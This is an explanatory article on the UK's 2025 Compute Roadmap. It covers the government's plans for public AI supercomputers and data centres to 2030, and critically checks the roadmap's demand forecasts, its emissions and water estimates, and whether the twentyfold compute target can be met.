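# The UK Compute Roadmap (2025): planning sovereign AI compute to 2030

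## What does the UK Compute Roadmap commit the government to?

The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) is a policy paper on the computing power that the United Kingdom should have by 2030 for artificial intelligence (AI) and scientific research. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 17 July 2025, under Keir Starmer's Labour government. It covers publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and, on a much larger scale, data centres that private companies would build. It sets out ten actions, a public budget of up to £2 billion and a timetable. The roadmap is a command paper, a document that ministers lay before Parliament, and has no legal force. The government's commitments therefore last only as long as ministers choose to fund and pursue them, which matters because Starmer's government and DSIT both ended in July 2026.

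### Compute and its units

Compute is the processing power of computer chips. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at the same time. Developers first use them for training, which means processing large amounts of data to gradually adjust the numbers that make up an AI model. They then run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. Large training runs need thousands of closely connected chips. Inference can benefit from being near users or their data, and DSIT expected it to account for most of the demand for compute.

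Planners usually measure the size of a data centre by its IT load, the electrical power that its computing equipment draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). This excludes the power used for cooling. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer, has 5,448 GPUs and needs less than 5MW, according to the team that built it (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*). DSIT forecasts that the country's AI data centres will need at least 6GW in 2030, more than a thousand times as much.

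DSIT measured public supercomputers in a different unit, the AI exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. DSIT put the capacity of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the group of public AI supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI, at 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025. The roadmap's explanatory box doesn't give the numerical precision of these calculations, and the figure means little without it. Climate and physics simulations typically store each number in 64 bits, which gives about sixteen significant digits. AI models can use much less precise numbers, down to 8 bits, which can represent only 256 different values, and a chip can do many more calculations per second with them. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues state that Isambard-AI's 21 exaFLOPS are 8-bit calculations. At 64 bits, the machine reaches about 250 petaFLOPS, a quarter of one exaFLOPS.

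Even at 8 bits, the official figure is a best case. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, lists a top 8-bit speed of 3,958 teraFLOPS per chip "with sparsity" and 1,979 without (a teraFLOPS is a millionth of an exaFLOPS). Sparsity is a mode in which the chip skips half the multiplications because developers have set half of a model's values to zero. For 5,448 chips, the total is 21.6 exaFLOPS with sparsity and 10.8 without, so the official figure is evidently based on the speed with sparsity. A model without those zeros could reach at most about half the speed the government advertises.

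The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by a different measure, their speed on Linpack, a test that solves a large system of equations at 64-bit precision. The Chinese machine that took first place in June 2026 reached 2.198 exaFLOPS (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). On the same test, the technical page *Isambard AI* gives an average of 171.8 teraFLOPS for each of 1,260 nodes, which makes about 216 petaFLOPS in total. The Bristol machine is therefore about a tenth as fast as the leader on Linpack, even though its 21 AI exaFLOPS is nearly ten times the leader's Linpack score. It ranked 15th in the November 2026 list, down from 11th a year earlier (Salmon, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, 2026).

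The UK government's launch press release, *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs*, says the expanded AIRR would be "vastly more powerful" than the world's leading supercomputers, a claim that calls for the same caution. Twenty times Isambard-AI's Linpack result would be about 4.3 exaFLOPS, roughly double that of the 2026 leader, but spread over several machines. This estimate assumes that the new chips have the same ratio of 8-bit to 64-bit speed as Isambard-AI's.

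### From the 2023 review to the roadmap

The plan goes back to the Future of Compute review, which Zoubin Ghahramani led. According to a government answer on the website Parallel Parliament, ministers wanted advice on the UK's compute needs over the next decade, including whether to invest in an exascale facility, a machine that reaches one exaFLOPS at full precision. The review appeared in spring 2023, and its recommendations included an AI Research Resource. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government responded with a £900 million fund for supercomputing.

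The AI part moved quickly. After the University of Bristol proposed a system of 3,000 GPUs, DSIT first called the university in August 2023, then asked for a system as large as the site's 5MW power supply would allow. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues estimated that this system would provide about thirty times the AI performance previously available in the whole UK. Together with Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, it forms the first phase of the AIRR.

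The exascale part stalled after Sunak's government chose Edinburgh as the site in October 2023. Starmer's government cancelled the project in August 2024, saying that its predecessor had never set the money aside, and the two sides have argued about that ever since. In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which called for a twentyfold expansion of the AIRR. The plan also introduced AI Growth Zones, which are sites for large data centres with help on planning and power, and a Sovereign AI Unit to back British AI companies. The Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years, supplied the funds, including up to £750 million to revive the Edinburgh project.

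The revived national supercomputer differs somewhat from the one Labour had cancelled. DSIT said it would replace ARCHER2, the existing service in Edinburgh, and handle both conventional simulation and AI. DSIT gave no speed for the machine, saying only that it would rank among the top five supercomputers "of today". That standard is fixed at mid-2025, and other countries' machines will have passed it by the time this one is running.

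### The ten actions

DSIT grouped the actions under four aims, which ministers repeated to MPs four days later in UK Parliament's *Publication of the UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). The backing for these aims varies considerably.

| Aim | Action | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Build a modern public compute ecosystem | 1. Invest up to £2 billion, expand the AIRR twentyfold and build the Edinburgh supercomputer | Public money and target dates |
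| | 2. Establish National Supercomputing Centres for data, software and skills | Public money; Edinburgh is the first, with no number for the rest |
| | 3. Partner with other countries and computing centres | Existing membership of EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership |
| Put compute to use | 4. Introduce a new model for allocating AIRR time | The government's own decision |
| | 5. Guarantee access for the Sovereign AI Unit and the AI Security Institute | A guarantee, without a stated share of capacity |
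| Build AI infrastructure | 6. Deliver large data centres through AI Growth Zones | Mainly private investment |
| | 7. Explore new ways to power them | An intention |
| | 8. Use the zones for research, AI adoption and local skills | Work with industry and local partners |
| Create sovereign, secure and sustainable capability | 9. Help British firms develop compute technologies | Test access to public machines and, later, to the zones |
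| | 10. Make compute a priority for the Sovereign AI Unit | A share, of no stated size, of the unit's £500 million |

Action 4, which changes how AIRR time is allocated, costs little and could make a big difference to researchers. DSIT complained that public supercomputers had been managed to maximise use, with too little attention to results. It wanted AIRR time to go to large, ambitious projects in line with national priorities, under the principle "Inclusivity, but not equality". A general track would still offer shorter projects to universities, companies and public bodies, and structured calls would serve scientific missions such as fusion or medical research. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangers, and the Sovereign AI Unit would each decide how to use their reserved shares.

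### Public money, private money and intentions

Only the public supercomputing programme has a budget in the ordinary sense. Of the £2 billion, over £1 billion is for the AIRR and up to £750 million is for Edinburgh. If Edinburgh receives the full amount, at most £250 million is left for the supercomputing centres, software, skills and other items. The £2 billion is also a ceiling, so the government could spend less and still meet its commitment. UKRI, the public body that funds research and would invest the Edinburgh money, announced a further £59 million for skills, training and access on the day of the launch. The AIRR funding comes with a measurable target of 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, up from 21 in 2025. The 2025 figure equals Isambard-AI's output alone, so it seems either to exclude Dawn or to lose Dawn's contribution in rounding.

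DSIT forecast that the UK would need at least 6GW of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, three times what it had in 2025, but did not commit to building any of it. Its stated goal was a core group of Growth Zones able to serve at least 500MW each by 2030, with at least one growing beyond 1GW. Investors would have to pay for the buildings and the chips, and if they did not, the government would miss its goal without breaking a spending promise. DSIT said public machines would make up only a small share of national capacity. It pointed to £44 billion of private investment in AI data centres over the previous twelve months as a sign that the money would come.

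Action 7 is an even weaker commitment. DSIT said it would "explore" on-site low-carbon generation, battery storage and small local grids, along with options for a zone that included advanced nuclear power, such as a small modular reactor. The press release of the same day said such reactors were among the sources that *will* power the zones' data centres, but the roadmap does not support that claim. Action 9 includes a similarly long-term aspiration, a Growth Zone running entirely on British-designed chips, systems and software. DSIT called this an ideal end state and gave no date for it.

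### The timetable

DSIT divided the programme into phases starting in 2025, 2027 and 2030. The first phase costs about £1 billion, including the £750 million for Edinburgh and roughly £250 million for AIRR hardware. DSIT also planned to open procurement competitions in 2025, including one for cloud computing, and to confirm the first Growth Zones by the end of that year. On 20 November, the UK government (2025) started the process for spending up to £250 million on AIRR compute.

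The phase from 2027 has a budget of up to another £1 billion, including about £750 million to expand the AIRR further. Annual investment is expected to pass £300 million in 2029. Edinburgh should come online early in 2027, and large-scale infrastructure should be going into the Growth Zones. Three quarters of the AIRR money falls in this later phase, so most of the twentyfold expansion always depended on ministers following through some years after the announcement.

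DSIT promised to fully refresh the roadmap in 2030, evaluate its delivery and impact, and start procuring a successor to the Edinburgh supercomputer. It committed no money to this phase, so the funding would have to come from the next Spending Review.

### After the change of government

On 8 June 2026, shortly before he left office, Starmer announced a "sovereign compute strategy" for home-grown AI start-ups and £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The announcement's focus on start-ups and chips overlaps with actions 9 and 10 and does not change the case for public supercomputers.

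Six weeks later Andy Burnham, also of Labour, was prime minister and had abolished DSIT. *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* (Jones, 2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds became business secretary, with science added to his brief. Peter Kyle, who signed the roadmap's foreword as technology secretary, and Rachel Reeves, who funded it as chancellor, both lost their posts.

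The government divided DSIT's work among three departments, though early coverage described a merger with the business department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Department for Business and Trade took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST, or BIST). AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, and digital government and telecoms went to the culture department. The fact sheet does not mention the AIRR or the Growth Zones. Kanishka Narayan, previously the junior minister for AI, gained the right to attend Cabinet, though Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, found it unclear how much of this scattered work he would oversee.

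As of early December 2026, Burnham's ministers do not appear to have formally reaffirmed, amended or replaced the roadmap. The online version, which DSIT last updated on 23 April 2026, is labelled as a publication of the Starmer government, but this does not mean it has been withdrawn.

In practice the new government has continued parts of the plan. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), an October announcement ahead of the Budget, included another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, £120 million for the AI Security Institute and money for chip design in Edinburgh. In November Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank invested in Fractile, a British chip firm whose founder had welcomed the roadmap at its launch (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). DBIST published the first evaluation of the AIRR that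 month, and Salmon still treated the roadmap's twentyfold target as the programme's commitment. The supercomputers are apparently under DBIST and AI strategy is under the Cabinet Office, so it is unclear which would carry out the refresh due in 2030.

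## How much computing power did the government expect the UK to need?

The roadmap's forecasts come from an evidence annex that DSIT (2025) published on the same day and revised in April 2026. DSIT commissioned the consultancy McKinsey to project supply and demand for data centre capacity in the UK up to 2035. In McKinsey's medium scenario, demand grows from 1.8GW of IT load in 2024 to 9.6GW in 2035. The low scenario ends at 7.4GW and the high one at 13.6GW. DSIT described the work as preliminary and wrote that it "does not represent an agreed government forecast".

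### From spending and chatbot use to gigawatts

McKinsey estimated several kinds of demand separately and added them up. For business use, it started from the value that each industry could gain by automating work with AI. It then estimated how much firms would spend on generative AI, given how quickly their industry adopts it and how much computation their typical uses need. Dividing that spending by the yearly cost per watt of running a data centre converts it to power demand. The annex lists this cost as £9.50 per watt in London. If McKinsey used that number, every £1 billion of annual spending became about 0.1GW of demand.

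McKinsey estimated public sector demand in much the same way, covering public services, healthcare and defence. For consumers, it forecast how many times a day a person with an internet connection would use a chatbot, then multiplied this by the computation needed for each exchange. For training, it took the known costs of companies such as OpenAI, assumed these costs would keep growing at their past rate, and again converted the spending into watts. It estimated demand from other AI work by subtracting generative AI's expected use from forecasts of NVIDIA's chip shipments. For traditional computing, such as databases and websites, it based its estimate on shipments of ordinary processors.

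Most of these calculations stop at 2030, and McKinsey extended them to 2035 in line with global trends. Traditional computing reaches 2.4GW in every scenario, so the scenarios differ only in AI demand, which is 5.0GW, 7.2GW or 11.2GW. Inference accounts for most of the growth. McKinsey estimated that inference made up 16% of UK demand in 2023 and would make up 57–71% in 2035.

Readers outside government can't rerun the model because many of the footnotes cite only an internal McKinsey analysis and a list of inputs. One input is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series in which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted extremely fast AI progress. The footnotes list it as a source for the growth in AI demand, the computation behind each chatbot answer and public sector demand, but don't show which numbers McKinsey took from it. Other inputs include expert interviews, chip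 specifications and data from the research group Epoch AI. For the annex's separate review of technology trends, DSIT gave the same questions to four AI research tools and merged their answers.

The annex also contains a clear mistake about costs. DSIT wrote that training GPT-4 in the UK would cost about £9.5 billion. According to a footnote, DSIT reached this figure by adding the yearly running cost of a 1GW data centre to a training cost of £32 million. Yet elsewhere in the annex, it estimated that training such a model takes between 10MW and 100MW, at most a tenth of that data centre's capacity.

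The starting figure for 2024 is doubtful too. McKinsey set demand at 1.8GW, the full capacity of the country's 330 or so data centres, as if they were all full. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, found that much of today's capacity sits unused. Electricity figures also suggest low use. Gabbatiss (2026), in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, reports that data centres consume just over 2% of the country's electricity and that average national demand was about 37GW in 2025. Data centres therefore use roughly 0.75GW, including cooling, which is less than half of their capacity. Operators normally keep some capacity spare for peaks and for customers who have booked space, but actual use is clearly well below 1.8GW.

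Oxford Economics expected UK data centres to use 26.2 terawatt hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *UK can only win global AI race with rapid nuclear rollout*. That is an average of 3GW, compared with 6.3GW of capacity in McKinsey's medium scenario. The two forecasts are compatible if data centres continue to draw about half their capacity. The association represents companies that want to sell the power, so it has an interest in high forecasts.

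### The size of the compute gap

To estimate supply, McKinsey used a commercial database to count data centres that were expanding, planned or announced. It added a guess at unannounced projects, based on how much of the five largest cloud companies' worldwide investment would go to the UK. That share had been about 9%, and McKinsey expected it to fall to 5% by 2030. It then varied the results to account for grid connection delays, projects that would never go ahead and the electricity available.

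DSIT called the difference between demand and supply the compute gap, and its headline claim was that the UK could face a gap of 5GW by 2030 "without intervention". That figure assumes the high demand scenario of 8.5GW and supply of 3.3GW. McKinsey expected medium demand, which makes the gap 3GW. DSIT included this in the annex, but only in the methods section near the end.

The annex's chart of supply in the medium scenario shows 3.2GW of AI capacity and 2.1GW of other capacity in 2030, or 5.3GW altogether. With medium demand, the gap between supply and demand shrinks to 1GW.

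| Demand in 2030 | Gap if supply is 3.3GW | Gap if supply is 5.3GW |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 5.1GW | 1.8GW | None (0.2GW to spare) |
| Medium: 6.3GW | 3.0GW | 1.0GW |
| High: 8.5GW | 5.2GW | 3.2GW |

DSIT did not explain why the annex has two supply figures for the same year. The 3.3GW probably belongs to the low scenario, in which planning and grid delays persist. If supply grew from 1.8GW in 2024 to 3.3GW in 2030 and kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach about 5.5GW in 2035, close to the low scenario's 5.4GW. A pessimistic supply figure is reasonable for a forecast of what happens if the government does nothing, but high demand depends on how popular AI becomes. The headline number is right only if supply is low and demand is high.

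The roadmap's call for at least 6GW of "AI-capable" capacity by 2030 is also hard to reconcile with the annex. McKinsey's medium forecast of demand for that year is 6.3GW, but this includes traditional computing. If traditional demand grows by 6% a year, as the annex assumes, AI accounts for only about 4.6GW of that. The roadmap's statement that 6GW is three times the 2025 level fits the country's total data centre capacity, but not its AI capacity. The same supply chart shows just 0.5GW of AI capacity in 2025, so 6GW for AI alone would be a twelvefold increase. DSIT seems to have relabelled a forecast for all data centres as a forecast for AI.

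All these estimates leave out any significant growth in training frontier models, the most advanced ones, in the UK. In the roadmap, however, DSIT cited a 10,000-fold rise in demand for compute at the frontier by the end of the decade, a figure that does not appear in the annex. It probably comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a developer could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 required. That estimate was for the largest training run feasible anywhere in the world, so it has little bearing on how many data centres the UK needs, especially as McKinsey assumed that developers would do most frontier training elsewhere.

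### Where the twentyfold target came from

The plan to expand the AIRR twentyfold dates from the AI Opportunities Action Plan, six months before the analysis that supports it. In the annex, DSIT wrote that a surge in public sector demand "underpins" the target. Public bodies could need 0.2GW by 2030. DSIT equated this with "up to an additional 420 exaFLOPs" and described it as twenty times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn.

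In the roadmap, DSIT gives 420 as the AIRR's target for 2030, but in the annex it describes 420 as an addition to the existing 21, which would bring the total to about 441.

DSIT also described the 420 exaFLOPS as a 22-fold rise in public sector demand between 2024 and 2030 in the high scenario. Its chart for the medium scenario shows public sector demand only doubling, from 0.1GW in 2025 to 0.2GW in 2030. Rounding could hide a somewhat larger increase, but nothing close to 22-fold. The figures do match if demand starts at 20 exaFLOPS, because a 22-fold rise would take it to 440, an addition of 420. Isambard-AI can deliver roughly 20 exaFLOPS, so DSIT seems to have compared the public sector's future demand with the present supply of research supercomputers and presented the result as growth in demand.

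The comparison in gigawatts is also imprecise. DSIT put the power of Isambard-AI and Dawn at "less than 0.01GW", and 0.2GW is twenty times 0.01GW. But Isambard-AI alone needs less than 0.005GW, so 0.2GW would run about forty machines like it. Together they would reach about 840 exaFLOPS by the government's way of counting, which is twice the target.

An even bigger problem is that the annex measures the wrong kind of demand. DSIT expected the 0.2GW to come mainly from inference in healthcare, such as models that read NHS scans. Hospitals need these models to be available at any hour, on systems approved for patient data. The AIRR mainly serves researchers, who apply for a block of computing time to run a project. Expanding it would do little for hospitals unless the government also changed what the machines are for. DSIT partly acknowledged the mismatch in scale, writing that the programme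 could not meet every need and would have to prioritise some users.

The annex has better evidence for a larger AIRR elsewhere, though it doesn't support a particular size. DSIT cited UKRI's report that one of its AI computing clusters was oversubscribed by 350% in the previous year. It also described RETFound, a model that detects eye diseases in retinal images. Its developers, at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, trained it on 8 to 16 GPUs for a month. Partly because they lacked computing power, they reduced the images from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128. The shortage harmed their research, but 16 GPUs are about 0.3% of the number in Isambard-AI, so the case shows the value of easier access more than the need for twenty times the capacity.

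### Emissions: out by a factor of about a thousand

In the annex's original version, DSIT (2025) estimated that AI compute in the UK would emit between 25,000 and 142,000 tonnes of CO₂ "by 2035", less than 0.05% of the national total. DSIT compared this to the emissions of 5,000 to 23,600 households.

DSIT's emissions range cannot be right. The medium projection for AI demand in 2035 is 7.2GW, or about 63TWh of electricity over a full year. The government aims for the grid to emit no more than 50g of CO₂ per kilowatt hour by 2030. At that rate, the data centres would emit about 3.2Mt a year, more than twenty times the top of DSIT's range.

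The climate news site Carbon Brief exposed the problem on 23 March 2026. Gabbatiss calculated that DSIT's highest figure, meant to reflect a pessimistic scenario for the grid, implied less than 2g of CO₂ per kilowatt hour. He also noticed that companies had reported higher emissions in planning applications for single data centres than DSIT had forecast for the whole country. He estimated that 11.2GW of data centres would emit around 2 Mt a year if gas supplied 5% of their electricity, and more than 30 Mt if they relied on it heavily. Tim Squirrel of the campaign group Foxglove called DSIT's figures "nonsense".

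DSIT declined to give Carbon Brief any more information about the analysis. It then deleted the figures from the annex and posted a notice saying it was updating the model. A government spokesperson said only that AI had to grow sustainably and that the Growth Zones supported development in areas with clean power.

In new figures released on 20 April, DSIT expected AI compute to emit between 34 and 123 MtCO₂ over the ten years from 2025 to 2035, or 0.9–3.4% of the UK's projected emissions. The old range appeared to cover a single year, so comparing it directly with this ten-year total exaggerates the change. The new range averages 3.4 to 12.3 Mt a year, about 90 to 140 times the old one. This is consistent with the hundredfold increase reported in Computer Weekly and in *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold* (Bambridge, 2026).

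In the change note to DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), officials did not admit to an error and wrote that they had updated the content "to reflect new analysis". The original chart suggests a simpler explanation, which is that someone probably misread the scale by a factor of a thousand and took a ten-year total for an annual figure. The chart's title covers 2025 to 2035, and its vertical axis, labelled "Thousands CO2", runs up to 160,000. If the unit is thousands of tonnes, the model's original results were 25 to about 142 million tonnes over the decade, not far from the range that replaced them.

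In the revision, DSIT also changed its account of who did the work. In July 2025 it said it had commissioned the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics to assess the environmental impacts. In April 2026 it said that someone on secondment from the firm had worked on the model at DSIT, and that the department had kept overall responsibility for the results.

The new range is at least plausible, and it depends heavily on the electricity grid. The low end assumes low demand and a grid that gets cleaner about as fast as the government plans. The high end assumes that demand is high and the UK misses its target of net zero emissions by 2050. Both include emissions from building data centres and making the hardware, but not from mining or disposal. It is less clear whether the government's climate plans allow for these emissions. According to Gabbatiss, the government's plan for meeting the 2035 climate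 target stated that AI growth was "not factored into" the emissions projections. Ed Miliband, then energy secretary, said that the forecasts for overall electricity demand covered AI growth.

### The water estimate is still wrong

DSIT corrected the emissions figures but left a similar mistake in the water figures. The revised annex projects that AI compute in the UK will consume between 0.1 and 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water in 2035. The original annex included a forecast that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres by 2027. By these figures, the UK alone would use at least fifteen times as much water in 2035 as the whole world in 2027. DSIT removed the global forecast from the revised annex, although it was the easiest way for a reader to spot the mistake.

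The estimate is also physically impossible. Data centres use water mainly for cooling, by letting it evaporate, and one kilowatt hour of heat evaporates about 1.5 litres. In the low scenario, 5GW of AI computing would consume 44TWh in 2035, so 0.1 trillion cubic metres of water would be almost 2,300 litres per kilowatt hour. DSIT probably wrote cubic metres instead of litres, which would again make the figure a thousand times too large. If it meant 0.1 to 0.5 trillion litres, data centres would use about 2 to 5 litres per kilowatt hour, which is still high but possible if the figure includes water used to generate the electricity.

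### A second estimate, from users

DSIT also paid for a study of demand that asked the people who use compute. The consultancy Technopolis won the £162,290 contract, which was to run from December 2025 to March 2026 (DSIT, 2025). DBIST published the study in November 2026.

The central method was a survey, Technopolis & London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, which covered current and expected use of high-performance computing and was open to anyone. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, invited users and people who expected to become users to respond in its call for input, *High-performance computing for AI*. Salmon reports that Technopolis warned that the responses probably overrepresent users of the national facilities.

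Technopolis estimated that the UK currently needs 33–40 billion NVIDIA H100 GPU-hours of AI compute a year, and projected that it would need 1.1 trillion by 2031. A year has 8,760 hours, so meeting current demand would take about 4 million H100s running continuously, and meeting demand in 2031 would take about 125 million. The annex's rule of thumb is that a million high-end GPUs need 1GW. On that basis, the UK already uses around 4GW for AI, more than twice the capacity of all its data centres in 2024. In 2031 it would need 125GW, over three times the country's average electricity demand. McKinsey's medium scenario for 2031 is 7.2GW, including traditional computing.

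The total is even harder to believe given Technopolis's estimate, in the same study, that national facilities meet about 15% of the demand for advanced compute. Fifteen percent of the total would be at least 5 billion GPU-hours a year. Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs could provide at most 48 million, about a hundredth of that. Survey bias may have inflated the 15%, but not plausibly by a factor of a hundred. Either the units are wrong or "demand" includes a lot of computing that people want but don't get. It is unclear from Salmon's account which is true, and the figure is no basis for deciding how much to build until DBIST explains it.

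Almost half of the survey respondents use local or private clusters, and companies rely heavily on commercial cloud services. Academics get just under a third of their computing from national facilities, so expanding the AIRR would matter much more to universities than to industry.

Technopolis also searched five years of academic publications for references to AI. These grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200%, and Technopolis concluded that demand would "likely be distributed, not concentrated in a small number of domains". This may be true of the number of users, but references to AI are a poor measure of computing time. A field that started with almost no AI papers can triple its output of them and still need very few GPUs.

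## Can the public supercomputing programme grow twentyfold by 2030?

By early December 2026 the AIRR could supply roughly 28 of the 420 AI exaFLOPS that DSIT promised for 2030. The government has earmarked nearly all the money needed for the rest, most of it for a single machine with no announced site. Whether that machine will be fast enough to meet the target depends partly on how the government measures its speed.

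### How the AIRR is meant to grow

DSIT planned to buy dedicated supercomputers for training and other large jobs, and to rent commercial cloud services for inference and sudden peaks in demand. It hoped that private companies would help design, build and possibly run new machines. It promised to buy from several chip suppliers and to reserve some capacity for experimental hardware.

Researchers would reach all of this through one website, AIRRPORT, and could use it to move their jobs and data between machines. A simpler version, "AIRRPortal", already gives access to both Isambard-AI and Dawn, according to a notice on the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2025). The National Supercomputing Centres would run the most powerful public machines. EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre, still called itself "the UK National Supercomputing Centre" in its autumn newsletter, so ministers have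 probably not named a second.

### What the government has bought

The AIRR did not grow for most of the first year. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Isambard-AI had no more chips in April 2026 than in July 2025, and Dawn still had about 1,024. The website *UK public-sector AI compute* lists Dawn's capacity as 1 AI exaFLOPS, which brings the total for the two machines to 22.

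The first addition was Zenith, a £36 million machine in Cambridge that uses AMD chips. The government announced the funding in January 2026, and the university launched the machine in June. BeBeez (2026) reported that its exact specifications were still secret at the launch, but *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) puts its performance at roughly six times Dawn's. That suggests about 6 AI exaFLOPS for Zenith, or about 5 if the sixfold increase is for the whole Cambridge site, including Dawn.

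The cloud service has been delayed. DSIT first planned a contract from March 2026 to March 2030, according to Find a Tender, but later moved the start to 23 June 2026 and the end to March 2029, with an option to extend. The contract is worth up to £250 million, and the winner would manage a range of cloud companies on the government's behalf. Officials published a call for cloud access on 17 July 2026, according to the update history of the UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2025). Later that month, DSIT still described the service as a future addition, and the government does not appear to have announced a supplier since.

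By far the largest purchase is a £750 million supercomputer that Starmer's government announced in June 2026. It will combine mainstream hardware with chips designed for inference. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice inviting offers to host the machine, sets out two phases. The first should start in early 2028 and use up to 10MW, and the second should bring the total to 20–30MW in the financial year 2029/30. Only UK organisations that are eligible for UKRI funding and have run national computing services could lead an offer. Companies could join as partners, a smaller role than the roadmap implied. Offers closed on 10 August, and the government has apparently not chosen a host.

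On 7 December 2026 ministers awarded chip contracts to the British firms Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). The contracts are part of an advance market commitment, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product that is not yet on the market if it meets an agreed specification. DSIT had planned to award the contracts in the summer.

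| Part of the AIRR | Budget | AI exaFLOPS | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI and Dawn | About £250m | 22 | Running |
| Zenith | £36m | 5–6 (estimate) | Launched in June 2026 |
| Cloud service | Up to £250m | Not stated | No supplier announced |
| Mixed-chip supercomputer | £750m | Not stated | Some chips ordered, no host announced |

The last three budgets total £1,036 million, which matches the "over £1 billion" in the roadmap. If they are all the funding for the expansion, the government has no large sum left to make up a shortfall.

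### The cost of 400 more exaFLOPS

The £250 million for Isambard-AI and Dawn is separate from the cloud budget of the same size. BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* describes it as the cost of the original programme, which consisted of the investments in those two machines. They therefore cost about £11 million per AI exaFLOPS. To add 400 AI exaFLOPS for £1 billion, the government can pay at most £2.5 million for each, a 4.5-fold reduction in price.

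In the evidence annex, the UK government used a 31% yearly gain in chip performance, which compounds to about 3.9-fold over five years. At that rate, £1 billion would buy about 340 AI exaFLOPS, and the AIRR would reach about 360. This is close to the target, but the calculation is generous because it assumes that better chips cost no more than today's and that the government buys all of them at the end of the five years.

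Prices have already fallen a long way. Zenith cost £6–7 million per AI exaFLOPS. Sunrise, a supercomputer for fusion research that is not part of the AIRR, cost £45 million for 6.74 exaFLOPS, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer*. That is just under £7 million per AI exaFLOPS, if the figure is for 8-bit calculations like Isambard-AI's. For the price to reach £2.5 million by 2030, performance per pound would have to improve by about a third every year.

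However, a quarter of the money will go on renting cloud computing. If a GPU like Isambard-AI's costs £2 an hour, the cloud budget excluding VAT would pay for about 4,400 of them running continuously until March 2029. They would provide about 17 AI exaFLOPS, but would not be available in 2030 unless the government extended the contract. Without them, the new supercomputer would have to supply about 375 AI exaFLOPS on its own. Its £750 million budget allows £2 million for each, and that also has to cover the data centre.

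Power is another constraint. A 30MW machine would need to deliver 12.5 AI exaFLOPS per megawatt to reach 375. Isambard-AI delivers a little over 4 and Sunrise 4.8, so the new chips would have to be about two and a half times as efficient as those the government bought in 2026. With only 20MW, they would have to be almost four times as efficient.

The government could close much of this gap by rating the new machine at 4-bit precision, since the roadmap doesn't specify which precision to use. Many newer AI chips run roughly twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Officials could then add the new machine's 4-bit figure to Isambard-AI's 8-bit figure. With chips only as efficient as Sunrise's, a 30MW machine would reach about 290 on this basis. The extra speed would help with inference, where many models work well at 4 bits, but training usually needs higher precision. The target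 therefore looks achievable if the government counts at 4 bits, but doubtful if it uses 8.

The choice of chips adds to the risk. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, £400 million of the £750 million will go on next-generation chips, including £150 million for the advance market commitment. Ministers want to give British chip designers an early customer, and the state is also an investor in one of them, Fractile. The chips must outperform current hardware to qualify, so they could be good value. But if a start-up fails to deliver, the programme will lose time even though the government won't have to pay, and the second phase is already due just before the 2030 deadline.

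DSIT wrote that it "may" provide an additional budget for running costs. At 20p per kilowatt hour, a machine that drew 20–30MW continuously would use £35–53 million of electricity a year. Over five years, the electricity would cost between a quarter and a third of the construction budget, and staff costs would add to that.

### Edinburgh is about a year late

The £750 million budget for the Edinburgh supercomputer includes running costs such as power and operational staff, as well as infrastructure and hardware, according to EPCC's *Next National Supercomputing Service*. UKRI (2026) estimated that the machine itself would cost £300–330 million, less than half of the total. The supercomputer is mainly for high-precision simulation and the government treats it as separate from the AIRR, so it should not count towards the 420 AI exaFLOPS.

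EPCC expects UKRI to choose a supplier in early 2027 and the service to start in the first quarter of 2028. DSIT had planned for the machine to be running in early 2027. Most of the delay came before the competition opened. In October 2025, UKRI (2025) told suppliers that it would "soon" invite bids, but it did not do so until the end of July 2026. On 30 July it also declared the contract exempt from the Procurement Act 2023 on national security grounds, so it will publish no more notices under that law and the competition will be harder for outsiders to follow.

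Work on the Edinburgh site began by June 2026, and builders completed the extension's frame in September. The extension will increase the computer room's power supply from 6MW to 30MW, of which the supercomputer can use 24MW. EPCC says the work is on schedule and should finish in autumn 2027 (*UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh*, 2026).

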